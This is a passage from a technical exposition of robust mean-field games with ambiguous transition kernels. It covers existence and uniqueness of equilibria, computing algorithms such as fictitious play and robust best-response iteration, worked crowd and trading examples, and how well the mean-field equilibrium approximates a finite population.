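At a fixed point, the new list on the left of the consistency condition equals the trial list on the right, so the population moves according to its own policy and a worst-case kernel. The list does not give a policy for states that nobody occupies, because the ratio νₜ(s, a)/μₜ(s) is 0/0 there. Langner and colleagues fill these gaps with optimal actions from the recursion. The policy is then optimal in every state and every row of the kernel is a worst case, so the two form a saddle point, as the definition requires.

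We still have to check Kakutani's conditions on Γ. Each Γ(ν) is non-empty because there is always a best action and a worst row. It is also convex. If we average two lists in Γ(ν), the average puts weight only on optimal pairs because both lists do. Each list has its own worst rows, and the averaged rows produce the population of the averaged list. These rows are admissible because the ambiguity set is convex, and they are still worst rows because the expected value is linear in the probabilities.

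The closed graph property follows from Berge's maximum theorem. If an objective and the set of available choices both vary continuously with a parameter, then the optimal value does too, and any limit of optimal choices is optimal in the limiting problem. Here the parameter is the path. By the theorem, Q_{T−1} varies continuously with the path, and so does V_{T−1}, the largest of finitely many such values. The objective at date T − 2 is therefore continuous, and the argument continues back to date 0.

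### What each assumption does

With finitely many states, actions and dates, ν is a finite list of numbers, and the possible lists form a closed and bounded set. The ambiguity sets must also be closed. If the chance of a performing portfolio in the credit market had to be strictly above the bottom of its interval, nature could approach the bottom but never reach it. Then no worst-case kernel would exist, and the definition of an equilibrium requires one.

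The game with two rival models has no equilibrium because its ambiguity set is not convex. Adding all values of p between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the set convex and restores the equilibrium at m = ½. Along a given path, the larger set doesn't make agents any more cautious, because the expected reward is linear in p and so still takes its minimum at 0.2 or 0.8.

This repair makes sense if each agent faces its own law, but not if all agents share one. When the laws can differ, half the agents can have a probability of 0.2 of ending up in state 1 and the other half 0.8, so half the population ends up there. If everyone shares the same law, m is either 0.2 or 0.8, and neither law allows the equilibrium value of 0.5.

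Rewards and ambiguity sets must also vary continuously with the population distribution. Suppose p can again take any value from 0.2 to 0.8, but state 1 pays 0.1 if at least half the population is there and −0.1 otherwise. At m = ½ the reward is now positive, so nature picks 0.2, and no equilibrium exists. Langner and colleagues require slightly more, an upper limit on how fast rewards and sets can change, but continuity is enough for existence because Berge's theorem requires nothing stronger.

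### Existence when the population never changes

Wang proves the corresponding theorem for stationary equilibria, and assumes only continuity. This proof also uses Kakutani's theorem, but there is no last date from which to show that values change continuously with the population. Discounting does this instead. For a population distribution μ, write B_μ(V) for the right-hand side of Wang's equation for V, and V_μ for its solution. Then for any two distributions μ and η,

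max |V_μ − V_η| ≤ max |B_μ(V_η) − B_η(V_η)| / (1 − γ),

where each maximum is over all states. With γ = 0.9, a change in the distribution that alters one step of the equation by at most 0.01 alters the solution by at most 0.1.

Wang's fixed point is a triple of a distribution μ, a policy π and a kernel p. The map sends this triple to every triple that consists of

- a distribution that π and p leave unchanged,
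- a policy that uses only optimal actions, given μ,
- a kernel that consists only of worst rows, given μ.

A suitable distribution always exists, because every Markov chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. If a chain has several, any weighted average of them is also stationary, so the set of stationary distributions is convex.

This proof and the finite-horizon proof by Langner and colleagues both need a fixed point to find the path, so they differ less fundamentally than Wang claims. Wang says the finite-horizon proof constructs the equilibrium by backward induction, but backward induction only finds the best response to a path that is already known.

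Wang's theorem gives a slightly stronger equilibrium than Wang's definition requires. The policy is optimal in every state, including those that nobody occupies, and is also the best policy against p\*.

### Why existence is open under the feedback definition

Liang and colleagues prove that their game has a stationary equilibrium for every finite population of N ≥ 2 agents. A finite population has only finitely many possible distributions, so a policy is a finite list of rules for choosing an action. With a hundred agents and two states, for example, the list has 200 rules, one for each possible combination of an agent's own state and the population distribution. Kakutani's theorem applies to such lists. The set of best responses is convex because of the hedging effect described earlier, in which a mixture of two equally good rules guarantees at least as much as either.

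In the limit of a very large population, every distribution is possible, so a policy becomes a function on a continuum of distributions. Liang and colleagues look for an equilibrium among policies that vary continuously with the distribution, because their results on large populations also require this continuity. They identify two obstacles to a general proof that one exists.

First, the set of continuous policies is not compact, so a sequence of them need not have a continuous limit. For example, if the probability of some action falls from 1 to 0 as a share rises past ½, and the fall becomes steeper and steeper along the sequence, the limiting policy jumps from 1 to 0 at ½.

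The second obstacle is that a continuous policy may have no continuous best response. Berge's theorem ensures that limits of best responses are best responses, but not that agents can choose a best response that varies continuously with the distribution.

A game that Wang built for a different purpose shows how easily this happens. Each agent is in state 0 or state 1 and either joins an activity or stays out. Staying out earns nothing, and joining earns 1 − 2m, where m is the current share of the population in state 1 (Wang also allows coefficients other than 2). Nature can move any agent to either state. An agent's own state doesn't affect its reward, and one agent can't change m, so the best policy is to join when m is below ½ and stay out when it is above ½, whatever the others do.

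This policy is a feedback equilibrium, and any other equilibrium differs from it only at m = ½. The policy jumps there from joining with probability 1 to staying out with probability 1, so the game has no continuous equilibrium. Yet the game meets all the conditions that Liang and colleagues place on rewards and ambiguity sets. A general existence theorem would therefore have to add conditions or allow discontinuous policies.

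Allowing jumps makes existence harder to prove when there are several decision dates. With a single date, the payment at the next date is a given function of the next distribution. If this function is continuous, Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium for each current distribution. With two dates, the value of the second-date equilibrium replaces the payment, and this value may jump as the distribution changes. If it does, the first-date problem lacks the continuity that the theorem needs.

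Liang and colleagues give an indirect way to prove existence, using finite populations. Suppose the equilibrium policies for all population sizes N are equicontinuous, which means that the same limit on how sharply a policy can respond to a change in the distribution works for every N. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, some subsequence of these policies then converges to a continuous policy, which they prove is an equilibrium of the mean-field game.

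The condition is hard to use because it concerns equilibria that nobody has computed, whereas the conditions of Langner and colleagues and of Wang concern the rewards and ambiguity sets. Liang and colleagues have no formula for the finite-population equilibria, even for the two-state game that they solve exactly in the mean-field limit. The condition is also not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. In Wang's joining game with a hundred agents, everyone joins at a share of 49% and stays out at 51%. With ten thousand agents, the switch happens between 49.99% and 50.01%. These policies are not equicontinuous, but the mean-field game still has its discontinuous equilibrium.

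Liang and colleagues described the general question as open in January 2026. Langner and colleagues compared the two theories in November 2026 and credited the feedback theory only with this conditional result.

### Several equilibria

The game without choices has three equilibria if we reverse the sign of the payoff in state 1. Let that payoff be ½ − m, so that agents in state 1 do worse when more agents are there, and let nature again pick any p from 0.2 to 0.8. If agents expect m = 0.2, the payoff is 0.3, so the worst case is p = 0.2 and the expectation is correct. If they expect m = 0.8, the payoff is −0.3, so the worst case is p = 0.8 and the expectation is again correct. At m = ½, the payoff is zero and every p is equally bad, so p = ½ gives a third equilibrium.

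| Reward in state 1 | Probabilities nature can pick | Fixed-path equilibria | Value under the feedback definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| m − ½ | 0.2 to 0.8 | m = ½, worth 0 | −0.0625 |
| m − ½ | only 0.2 or 0.8 | none | −0.06 |
| ½ − m | 0.2 to 0.8 | m = 0.2, worth 0.06; m = ½, worth 0; m = 0.8, worth −0.24 | −0.24 |
| ½ − m | only 0.2 or 0.8 | m = 0.2, worth 0.06; m = 0.8, worth −0.24 | −0.24 |

The three equilibria give agents very different values to count on, although the game and the ambiguity set are the same. If the agents share one law, only the lowest value is guaranteed. An agent who counts on 0.06 expects few others in state 1, but a common probability of 0.8 would send most of them there and leave the agent with −0.24. Repeating the search for the worst kernel with each candidate applied to everyone, as suggested for the banks, therefore rules out two of the three equilibria. This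 test does not always leave an equilibrium, however. In the first version of the game, the only equilibrium is worth 0, but a common probability of 0.25 lowers the reward to −0.0625.

### The monotonicity condition

Standard mean-field games can also have several equilibria, for example when agents want to be wherever the others are. Lasry and Lions found a condition that rules this out. It applies when the kernel does not depend on the population distribution, and when the reward is the sum of a private part, which depends only on the agent's own states and action, and a part f(s, μ) that depends on its state and the population. The condition, written here for rewards, is

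Σₛ (μ(s) − ν(s)) (f(s, μ) − f(s, ν)) < 0 for any two different distributions μ and ν.

Roughly, states become less attractive as they fill up. The original fleet satisfies the condition because, for two shares x and y at the far ground, the sum is −20(x − y)².

To see why the condition gives uniqueness, suppose there are two equilibria, one with path μ and policy π, the other with path ν and policy σ. Agents on the first path cannot gain by switching to σ, and agents on the second cannot gain by switching to π. Add these two inequalities. The private parts of the rewards cancel, because each policy leads an agent through the same states with the same probabilities on either path. What remains is

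Σₜ Σₛ (μₜ(s) − νₜ(s)) (f(s, μₜ) − f(s, νₜ)) ≥ 0.

Under the condition, every date at which the paths differ contributes a negative amount, so the two paths must be the same. The policies may still differ if agents are indifferent between some actions.

The version of the game without choices that pays ½ − m also satisfies the condition, since the sum is −(m − n)² for any two shares m and n, yet it has three fixed-path equilibria. The condition ensures uniqueness in standard games because agents steer away from crowded states. Here only nature steers agents, and it steers them towards whatever is worse for them. It sends more agents to state 1 when that state is crowded and keeps them out when it is empty.

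If the payoff in state 1 is m − ½, the sum is (m − n)², which violates the condition, but the equilibrium is still unique. More generally, when agents have no choices and the ambiguity sets don't depend on the population, the same proof with the inequalities reversed shows that there is at most one equilibrium path if the sum is always positive.

In most games both the agents and nature have choices, and neither sign is enough. Going from one equilibrium to another changes both the policy and the kernel. Since the agent and nature each choose optimally, changing only the policy cannot raise the agent's reward, and changing only the kernel cannot lower it. Neither inequality covers a change in both, so we can no longer use them to compare the two equilibria.

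The condition doesn't ensure uniqueness under the feedback definition either. In the one-period game of Liang and colleagues, the condition holds because the final payoff in state 1 rises as fewer players occupy that state, but ambiguity turns the game's single equilibrium into a range of feedback equilibria.

### When the equilibrium is unique

None of the three theories has a general uniqueness theorem, but in some simple games we can check uniqueness directly. Two examples are the two-state game of Liang and colleagues and the credit market when extra risk management costs less than it adds to the chance of a performing portfolio (κ < δ). In that credit market, each bank has a single best action and a single worst case, whatever the other banks do, so the starting distribution determines the whole path.

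Wang has a more general condition, intended mainly for computation. For each population distribution μ, we select one optimal action in each state and one worst row for each state and action, which together give the probabilities K_μ(s′ | s) of moving from state s to state s′. Let ρ be the largest total-variation distance between any two rows of K_μ, over all μ. Let L be the largest ratio of the change in any row to the change in μ, both measured as sums of absolute differences. If ρ + L is below one, moving two populations forward by one date, each under its own K_μ, shrinks the distance between them to at most ρ + L times its previous value, so at most one distribution can reproduce itself.

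This shows that the equilibrium is unique for one way of breaking ties, but other ways may give different equilibria. In the joining game, rewards don't depend on where an agent goes next, so every row is a worst row. If the modeller always selects the row that leads to state 0, ρ and L are both zero and the only fixed point is m = 0. Selecting the row that leads to state 1 gives m = 1. Every population distribution belongs to some stationary equilibrium of this game, since nature can leave all agents where they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of these equilibria ranges from 10 at m = 0 to 0 when m is ½ or more.

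If there are no ties, the condition rules out all other equilibria. In the stationary credit market, a bank's current state has no effect on its next one, so ρ is zero. L, the strength of the market's influence on each bank, is 0.3. Their sum is well below one, and both the best action and the worst row are unique at every distribution, so 0.214 is the only possible long-run share in a stationary equilibrium.

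## How is an equilibrium computed?

The existence proofs use Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point but gives no way to find it. The simplest method is to guess the population's path, work out how agents and nature respond to it, and use the path their responses produce as the next guess. Langner and colleagues apply this method to finite-horizon games.

### Guess, respond, repeat

Their algorithm has four steps:

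1. Set μ₀ to the given starting distribution and guess μ₁, …, μ_{T−1}.
2. Run the backward recursion along this path. This gives a best action for every date and state, and a worst row for every date, state and action. Together they form a policy π and a kernel p.
3. Compute a new path from μₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ Σₐ μₜ(s) πₜ(a | s) pₜ(s′ | s, a, μₜ).
4. If the path has changed, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and return the path, π and p.

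A sweep is one pass through steps 2 and 3. If a sweep leaves the path unchanged, the result is an equilibrium, because π and p are a saddle point along the path and also reproduce it.

In the credit market, neither the best action nor the worst case depends on the path, so the algorithm stops quickly. With three decision dates and an initial guess of 0.5 at every date, the first sweep gives m₁ = 0.3 and m₂ = 0.3, the second corrects m₂ to 0.24, and the third changes nothing. m₂ takes a second sweep because the published pseudocode updates the last date first, using the old guess for the previous date.

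Langner and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm always stops, and in some games it never does.

### The cost of a sweep

Nearly all the work lies in finding the worst rows. For a Wasserstein ball, each search is a linear programme, meaning that both the objective and the constraints are linear. Let w(y) be the reward for moving to state y plus the value of being there, and let f(x, y) be the amount of probability that nature moves from x to y. Nature minimises

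Σₓ Σ_y f(x, y) w(y)

over all f ≥ 0 such that Σ_y f(x, y) = p̂(x) for every x, and Σₓ Σ_y d(x, y) f(x, y) ≤ ρ. The worst row is then p(y) = Σₓ f(x, y). With S states, the programme has S² unknowns and S + 1 constraints besides f ≥ 0.

A standard duality argument reduces this to a search over a single number z ≥ 0, the price of transport per unit of distance. The minimum equals the largest value of

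Σₓ p̂(x) min over y of [ w(y) + z d(x, y) ] − zρ.

In the earlier three-position example, the maximum is at z = 6 and equals 6.2, which matches the worst case already found. Intervals and total-variation balls are easier still, because they only require sorting the next states by w and shifting probability towards the worst ones. Relative entropy gives a convex problem instead of a linear one, but it also reduces to a search over one number, θ in the earlier formula.

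A sweep takes T · S · A such minimisations, where A is the number of actions, and about T · S² · A multiplications to move the population forward. With five positions, three actions and two dates, a sweep requires 30 linear programmes with 25 unknowns each. The number of agents does not affect the amount of computation. Langner and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

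### When the guesses go in circles

In the earlier game without choices, the payoff in state 1 is m − ½ and nature picks a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. The only fixed-path equilibrium is m = ½. If the first guess for m is 0.6, state 1 has a positive payoff, so nature picks 0.2, which becomes the next guess. The payoff is then negative, so nature picks 0.8. The guesses alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

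Averaging solves the problem here. Agents and nature respond to the average of the first guess and all the paths since, rather than to the latest path alone. The averages are 0.6, 0.4, 0.533, 0.45, 0.52, 0.467 and so on. After k terms, the average is within 0.2/k of ½, so it is 0.498 after a hundred terms.

The kernel must also be averaged, because nature's latest response is always 0.2 or 0.8 and neither reproduces a share near ½. The average of all its responses approaches ½, and this average is admissible only because the ambiguity set is convex. If nature could pick only 0.2 or 0.8, its responses would be the same and the averaged path would still approach ½, but the game would have no equilibrium. A program that checked only whether the path had settled would wrongly report one.

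Cycles also arise from the agents' own choices. For the cautious fleet, a guess of 40% at the far ground makes everyone stay, so the next guess is 0. At 0, everyone tries to cross and half arrive in the worst case. At 50%, everyone stays again, so plain iteration alternates between 0 and 50%. With averaging, the guess approaches the equilibrium share of 34%, and in the long run everyone tries to cross in 68% of the sweeps, which is the probability of trying in equilibrium. In games with several states, averaging should use the shares νₜ(s, a) from the existence proof, because a plain average of policies would give too much weight to states that few agents occupy.

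This averaging is called fictitious play. Muller and colleagues list it as one of three families of methods for standard mean-field games, along with contraction methods and online mirror descent, which adjusts the policy gradually. None of the three discrete-time theories of ambiguity has a convergence proof for fictitious play. If the reward in state 1 is ½ − m instead, plain iteration reaches an equilibrium in one sweep, but the first guess determines which one. It reaches 0.2 from a guess below ½ and 0.8 from a guess above ½.

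### A crowd in front of a stage

Langner and colleagues test their algorithm on two games. The first describes concertgoers on a line of five positions, numbered 0 to 4, with the best view at position 2. The game has two decision dates. At each date a person can move one position left or right at a cost of 0.25, or stay for free. The crowd then pushes everyone one position left, one right or not at all, each with probability 1/3 under the nominal kernel, and nobody can leave the line. Arriving at position y earns

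1 − ½|y − 2| − log(μ(y) + 10⁻⁷),

where μ(y) is the share of people who were there before the move. At the start, the shares at the five positions are 20%, 10%, 5%, 25% and 40%, so most people are on the right. Nature can pick any distribution within a Wasserstein radius of 0, ¼, ⅓, ½ or 1 of the nominal one.

At radius 0, if the first guess is that the shares stay as they are, one sweep reaches the equilibrium and a second leaves it unchanged. At the first date, people at positions 0, 3 and 4 move towards the centre and the others stay, so the shares become 10%, 20%, 33%, 23% and 13%. The centre cannot hold more than a third of people, because the push gives nobody a better than one-in-three chance of landing there. At the second date everyone stays. For example, aiming for the centre from position 3 would add only 0.03 to the expected reward, at a cost of 0.25.

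Langner and colleagues find that as the radius grows, the equilibrium value falls and people leave the centre, at first mainly for position 3. At large radii almost everyone ends up at positions 0 and 4. The policies also change, so that people at position 0 stop moving towards the centre at the first date and people at the centre resist being pushed to the right at the second date.

The edges fill up because nature sends people where their reward is lowest. Crowded positions give low rewards, so nature adds to the crowd there, which lowers the rewards further. The logarithm strengthens this feedback. The reward for arriving at the centre is about 2.1 when a third of the crowd is there and 17.1 when it is empty, so nature has a strong incentive to keep people away from empty positions. The same feedback produced three equilibria in the game with reward ½ − m, so the crowd game may also have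 several at large radii. Langner and colleagues report only one for each radius and do not compare different initial guesses.

### Trading in an illiquid market

The second test is the trading game described earlier. Holding the asset at the end of a date pays 1000 − 2000m, and 10% of agents hold it at the start. An attempt to buy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7m under the nominal kernel, and an attempt to sell fails with probability 0.7m. A holder who does nothing loses the asset with probability 0.2, but paying 50 prevents this. Nature can raise or lower each probability by up to the radius.

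The game is small enough to solve by hand. The table uses the coefficients of Langner and colleagues and gives the equilibria for their five radii. The last column is the average reward that agents count on at the start.

| Radius | Share holding the asset after the first date | Chance that a buyer gets the asset at the second date, in the worst case | Reward that agents count on |
|---|---|---|---|
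| 0 | 92.5% | 35% | 134 |
| ¼ | 68.7% | 77% | 236 |
| ⅓ | 60.4% | 91% | 273 |
| ½ | 43.7% | 19% | 316 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Langner and colleagues point out that the worst case in the third column reverses. For a buyer at the second date, the worst case is to succeed when more than half the agents hold the asset, because it then loses money, and to fail when fewer than half hold it. At the three middle radii, everyone tries to hold the asset at the first date, and the share that succeeds is 0.937 minus the radius. This share falls below one half at a radius of about 0.44, between the tested values of ⅓ and ½.

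They also write that the equilibrium value falls as the radius grows, but with their coefficients it rises from 134 to 316 across the four smallest radii in the table. It peaks at about 350 near a radius of 0.44, where the share of holders passes one half. A larger ambiguity set can only lower the value along a given path, but here the path changes too. With more ambiguity, agents assume fewer others will manage to buy, so they expect a less crowded market.

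That expectation may be badly wrong if one law applies to everyone. Suppose agents follow the equilibrium policy for a radius of ½ and the nominal kernel is correct. Then 93.7% hold the asset after the first date, and the average reward is 39 instead of 316. The supposed guarantee therefore fails under the best estimate itself, which lies well inside the ambiguity set.

At radius 0, plain iteration cycles in this game as well. If all initial holders pay to keep the asset at the first date, the share rises to 93.7%. Crowding then makes keeping the asset worth only 45 more to them than risking its loss. This is less than the 50 it costs, so none would pay. If none pay, the share is 91.7% and keeping the asset is worth 53 more, so all would pay. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two shares. In the exact equilibrium, 39% of the initial holders pay. Langner and colleagues report that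 all of them pay, which is only approximately an equilibrium because a holder could gain about 5 by not paying.

### An algorithm with a guarantee

For the stationary game, Wang proposes Robust Best-Response Iteration and proves that it converges under certain conditions. Given a population distribution μ, solve the agent's problem as if μ were permanent, and select best actions and worst rows. These give the transition probabilities K_μ(s′ | s) of the uniqueness result. Moving the population forward by one date gives

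F(μ)(s′) = Σₛ μ(s) K_μ(s′ | s).

If F(μ) = μ, then μ, the selected policy and the selected kernel form a stationary robust equilibrium. The algorithm looks for such a μ as follows:

1. Choose a first guess μ⁰ and a step size α between 0 and 1.
2. Solve the equation for V at the current guess μᵏ by repeated substitution, until V changes by less than a chosen tolerance.
3. Select the best actions and the worst rows, and compute F(μᵏ).
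4. Set μᵏ⁺¹ = (1 − α)μᵏ + αF(μᵏ).
5. Stop if μᵏ⁺¹ is close enough to μᵏ. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Each substitution multiplies the error in V by the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9 it takes 66 substitutions to make the error a thousand times smaller, and each substitution requires S · A minimisations.

The convergence proof uses the two numbers from the uniqueness result: ρ, the largest total-variation distance between two rows of K_μ, and L, which limits how fast the rows change with μ. For two distributions μ and η, write

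F(μ) − F(η) = μ(K_μ − K_η) + (μ − η)K_η.

With distances measured as sums of absolute differences, the first term is at most L times the distance between μ and η, and the second is at most ρ times that distance. If ρ + L is below one, F is therefore a contraction, with exactly one fixed point μ\*, and

|μᵏ − μ\*| ≤ qᵏ |μ⁰ − μ\*|, where q = 1 − α(1 − ρ − L).

If each sweep computes F with an error of at most e, the guesses end up within e/(1 − ρ − L) of μ\*.

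In the stationary credit market, ρ + L is 0.3. Starting from a share of 0.5 with α = 1, the algorithm gets within 0.001 of the equilibrium share in five sweeps. With α = ½, the bound guarantees this accuracy only after fourteen sweeps. Under Wang's condition, q is smallest at α = 1, so the proof gives no reason to take smaller steps.

Smaller steps can help when the condition fails, but they may not be enough. In the game without choices that pays m − ½, a step size of 0.1 leaves the guesses alternating between 0.484 and 0.516. Fictitious play avoids this because its steps keep shrinking. Small steps also make the stopping rule unreliable. Two distributions differ by at most 2 in this measure, so with α = 0.001 no step can exceed 0.002. A tolerance of 0.002 would then stop the algorithm after one sweep, wherever it started.

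Wang also considers moving the population directly to the long-run distribution of K_μ instead of forward by one date. Each sweep then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by L/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.6 and L = 0.2, this factor is 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the one-date version. Both versions need ρ + L to be below one.

### How restrictive the condition is

The requirement on ρ is often easy to meet. If at least 10% of the transition probability from each state is spread over the same next states in the same proportions, then ρ is at most 0.9.

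The requirement on L is much stronger. With finitely many actions, the selected action cannot change gradually as the population changes. Where it switches, K_μ jumps and L is infinite, unless both actions lead to the same next-state probabilities at that point. The theorem therefore mainly covers games in which the best action doesn't depend on the population, such as the credit market, and excludes games like the fleet, where agents choose a ground based on where the others are.

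The worst rows can also jump. For total-variation and Wasserstein balls, Wang shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size grows with the radius. Suppose the total-variation radius is 0.1 and the remaining terms give ρ + L = 0.5. Each row can then differ from its nominal value by 0.2 in summed absolute differences, which adds at most 0.4 to the difference between two selected rows. Convergence is therefore guaranteed only to within 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 of the equilibrium, on a scale where two distributions are at most 2 apart. If ρ + L is 0.8, the bound rises to 2, which every distribution satisfies.

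Wang smooths the policy by replacing the best action with a softmax rule, under which agents choose action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). A larger τ makes the policy change more gradually with the population but also makes agents choose bad actions more often. The policy's guaranteed value falls short of the best by at most τ log(A)/(1 − γ).

This trade-off can be severe. With two actions, γ = 0.9, and a reward that falls by C times the share of agents at the next state, a change in the population can alter the values by up to 5C times its size. If it reaches that limit, convergence requires τ above 10C, and the bound on the loss exceeds 69C. Congestion can lower an agent's total reward by at most 10C, so even a policy that ignored congestion would have a tighter guarantee. The softmax rule also does not smooth nature's jumps, so the cycle remains in the game without choices,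 where there is no policy to smooth.

Wang describes the method as the first concrete algorithm with convergence guarantees for these games. The proof is sound, but its conditions exclude most games whose equilibrium is hard to compute. Wang argues that such conditions are standard even without ambiguity, and leaves adapting methods with weaker conditions to future work.

One candidate is Mean-Field PSRO (Policy Space Response Oracles), which Muller and colleagues developed for standard games. It keeps a short list of deterministic policies and finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies. It then adds the best response to the resulting population and repeats. If the best response is already on the list, the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. The method must eventually reach this point because there are finitely many deterministic policies. It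 does not require a contraction, but finding the restricted equilibrium can be a non-convex problem, which Muller and colleagues solve with an evolutionary search. A version for ambiguous kernels would also have to find nature's responses.

### Robust and non-robust policies compared

Wang tests the stationary equilibrium on a ring of states, where agents can stay or try to move one state clockwise. Moves sometimes slip, and the nominal kernel also includes a small chance of landing anywhere on the ring. Agents earn a reward for reaching a goal state and incur penalties for their actions and for crowding in their next state, with larger penalties for more crowded states. The ambiguity sets are balls around the nominal kernel, measured by absolute differences or by relative entropy.

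For each kind of ball, Wang computes a robust equilibrium at one radius and a standard equilibrium from the nominal kernel, then evaluates both in the worst case at a range of radii. As the radius grows, the value of the standard equilibrium drops sharply, while that of the robust one falls much less. Wang shows this in a graph and does not state the size of the difference.

Part of this result is true by definition, because if the population is the same, no policy has a higher worst-case value than the robust policy at the radius for which it was computed. The informative comparisons are at other radii, especially at zero, where they would show how much value the robust policy loses when the nominal kernel is correct. The test also provides little evidence about convergence, since Wang does not report whether the game satisfies the contraction condition.

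### Learning from samples

Both algorithms take the ambiguity sets as given. But Wang is motivated by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn policies from experience, often in a simulator. Simulators are never exact, and their errors can compound. If one agent moves slightly differently in reality than in the simulator, the others face a different environment and respond to it, which changes the first agent's environment.

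Robust versions of these methods guard against such errors, but Wang reports recent work showing that, without further assumptions, the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of agents. A general game has a separate row of transition probabilities for every combination of actions. With three actions each, ten agents have 59,049 combinations and twenty have about 3.5 billion. In a mean-field game, an agent needs only one row for each of its own state-action pairs, given the population distribution.

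This makes the computation needed to find an equilibrium independent of the number of agents, but it doesn't settle how much data is needed. If the kernel does not depend on the population, the earlier bound for total-variation balls gives a rough estimate. For a game with five states and three actions, a radius of 0.1 requires about 460 observations of each state-action pair, or 6,800 in all. If the kernel does depend on the population, data collected under one population distribution may be of little use for estimating the kernel under another. The agents would need data near the equilibrium distribution, which they don't know until they have computed the equilibrium. Wang gives no bound on the number of samples for this case.

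### Computing a feedback equilibrium

Liang and colleagues give a way to check a feedback equilibrium but no algorithm for finding one. Repeated substitution yields the guaranteed value of a given policy, and the one-step test then shows whether anyone can gain by deviating from it. They note that the test simplifies computation.

Each step is still much harder than under the fixed-path definition. Nature's table determines both the agent's next state and the next population distribution μ⁺, so nature's objective contains products such as p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, μ⁺), in which both factors depend on the table. The minimisation is therefore no longer a linear programme and cannot be solved row by row. The policy must also be an equilibrium at every distribution, including those where several equilibria exist or where the policy jumps.

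A computer would have to approximate the distributions with a grid. With steps of one percentage point, the grid has 101 points for two states, 5,151 for three, about 4.6 million for five and about 4.3 trillion for ten.

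## Does the equilibrium describe a large but finite population?

Every equilibrium so far assumes infinitely many agents, but a fleet may have fifty boats and a credit market a few thousand banks. The mean-field policy is useful for a finite population only if no agent can gain much by deviating from it. This follows from averaging when the transition probabilities are known, as in the original fleet, but can fail however many agents there are when the probabilities are ambiguous.

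### The robust game with N agents

Let μᴺₜ be the share of the N agents in each state at date t. The guaranteed reward of agent i is

Jᵢ(π¹, …, πᴺ) = min over nature's choices of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sⁱₜ, aⁱₜ, sⁱₜ₊₁, μᴺₜ) ],

with γ = 1 if the horizon is finite. The policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium if nobody can raise this guarantee by more than ε by changing policy alone. Nature minimises separately for each i, so two agents in the same game may fear different laws.

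The three discrete-time theories give nature different powers in the finite game and ask for different conditions.

| | Liang and colleagues | Langner and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nature picks at each date | One table for all agents, with similar rows for similar actions | One row for each state and action, shared by the agents to whom it applies | A separate row for each agent |
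| What a policy depends on | Own state and observed distribution | Own state and date | Own state |
| Condition for an ε-Nash equilibrium at large N | The policy is continuous in the distribution | Worst-case kernels of the finite games approach the mean-field one | What a deviator experiences approaches its mean-field counterpart |

### Why averaging is no longer enough

Suppose first that everyone knows the kernel and that all agents but one follow the mean-field policy π\*. The population then stays close to the equilibrium path μ\*, because the randomness in individual transitions averages out and one agent has little effect on the population. The remaining agent's reward under any policy π is therefore close to G(μ\*, π, p), its reward when the population path is fixed at μ\*. Since π\* maximises G(μ\*, π, p) over π, the agent can gain at most twice the approximation error by deviating,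 and this error vanishes as the number of agents N grows.

Under ambiguity, the argument has to compare guaranteed payoffs, which are minimums over nature's choices. In the finite game, those choices also affect how the other agents move, so the minimum may be lower than the one calculated with the population's path held fixed.

The game without choices that pays ½ − m in state 1, with p between 0.2 and 0.8, shows how much this can matter. Its fixed-path equilibrium at m = 0.2 has a value of 0.06. With N agents and one law for all of them, an agent expects

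p · (½ − p − (1 − p)/N),

where the last term reflects the agent's own weight in m. The minimum is at p = 0.8 and equals −0.24 − 0.16/N. With ten agents the guarantee is −0.256, and with ten thousand it is −0.24002. It converges, but not to 0.06.

No agent in this game can deviate, so the "policy" is an equilibrium for every N. This is no longer true if agents may waive the payoff in advance and receive 0 instead. An agent who takes m = 0.2 as given prefers to keep the payoff, which seems to guarantee 0.06, so it is a fixed-path equilibrium for everyone to keep it. But in the finite game, an agent raises its guarantee by more than 0.24 by waiving the payoff, however many agents there are.

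### Approximation under the feedback definition

The difficulty does not arise under the feedback definition, where nature moves the whole population in the mean-field game too. Liang and colleagues prove that if a mean-field equilibrium policy is continuous in the population distribution, then for any positive ε it is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the N-agent game once N is large enough. They need only the conditions on rewards and ambiguity sets that their other theorems use.

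Their proof first bounds the role of luck. Fix a table of transition probabilities. With d states, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the distribution of the other N − 1 agents differs from its expected value by δ or more, in summed absolute differences, with probability at most

2d · exp(−2(N − 1)δ²/d²).

With two states, about 1,200 agents are enough to keep the share of agents in each state within five percentage points of its expected value with 99% probability. This bound is the same whichever table of transition probabilities nature chooses.

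The guaranteed values of the common policy in the two games converge as N grows. At a given distribution, the worst case in both games is a minimum over the same set of tables. If two functions on that set differ by at most δ everywhere, their minima differ by at most δ. Let e be the largest gap between the finite and the mean-field values, and let η be the error that luck causes in one step. Then e ≤ η + γe, so e ≤ η/(1 − γ), which vanishes as N grows. The one-step test completes the argument by reducing all possible deviations to deviations at a single date.

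Continuity of the policy matters because η is small only if the mean-field value varies continuously with the distribution. If the value jumped at the distribution the population is heading towards, a finite population would fall sometimes on one side of the jump and sometimes on the other, and its agents would earn an average of the two values. But a continuous policy is not necessary, because the equilibrium policy of the joining game jumps at a share of one half and is still an exact equilibrium for every N when all agents share one law.

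The theorem does not give the size of N required, but we can work it out for the two-state game that Liang and colleagues solve exactly, where each agent chooses an effort equal to the share m in state 2. If m starts above R, the guaranteed value is linear in m, so chance fluctuations cancel and the value is the same for every N. The only new incentive in a finite population is that an agent who moves from state 1 to state 2 raises m by 1/N and benefits from this later. The best deviation at a single date is therefore to raise effort by 1/(2N), which gains 1/(8N²). With R = 0.2 and a hundred agents, no deviation of any length gains more than 0.000023, compared with a guaranteed value of 0.147 at a starting share of 0.3.

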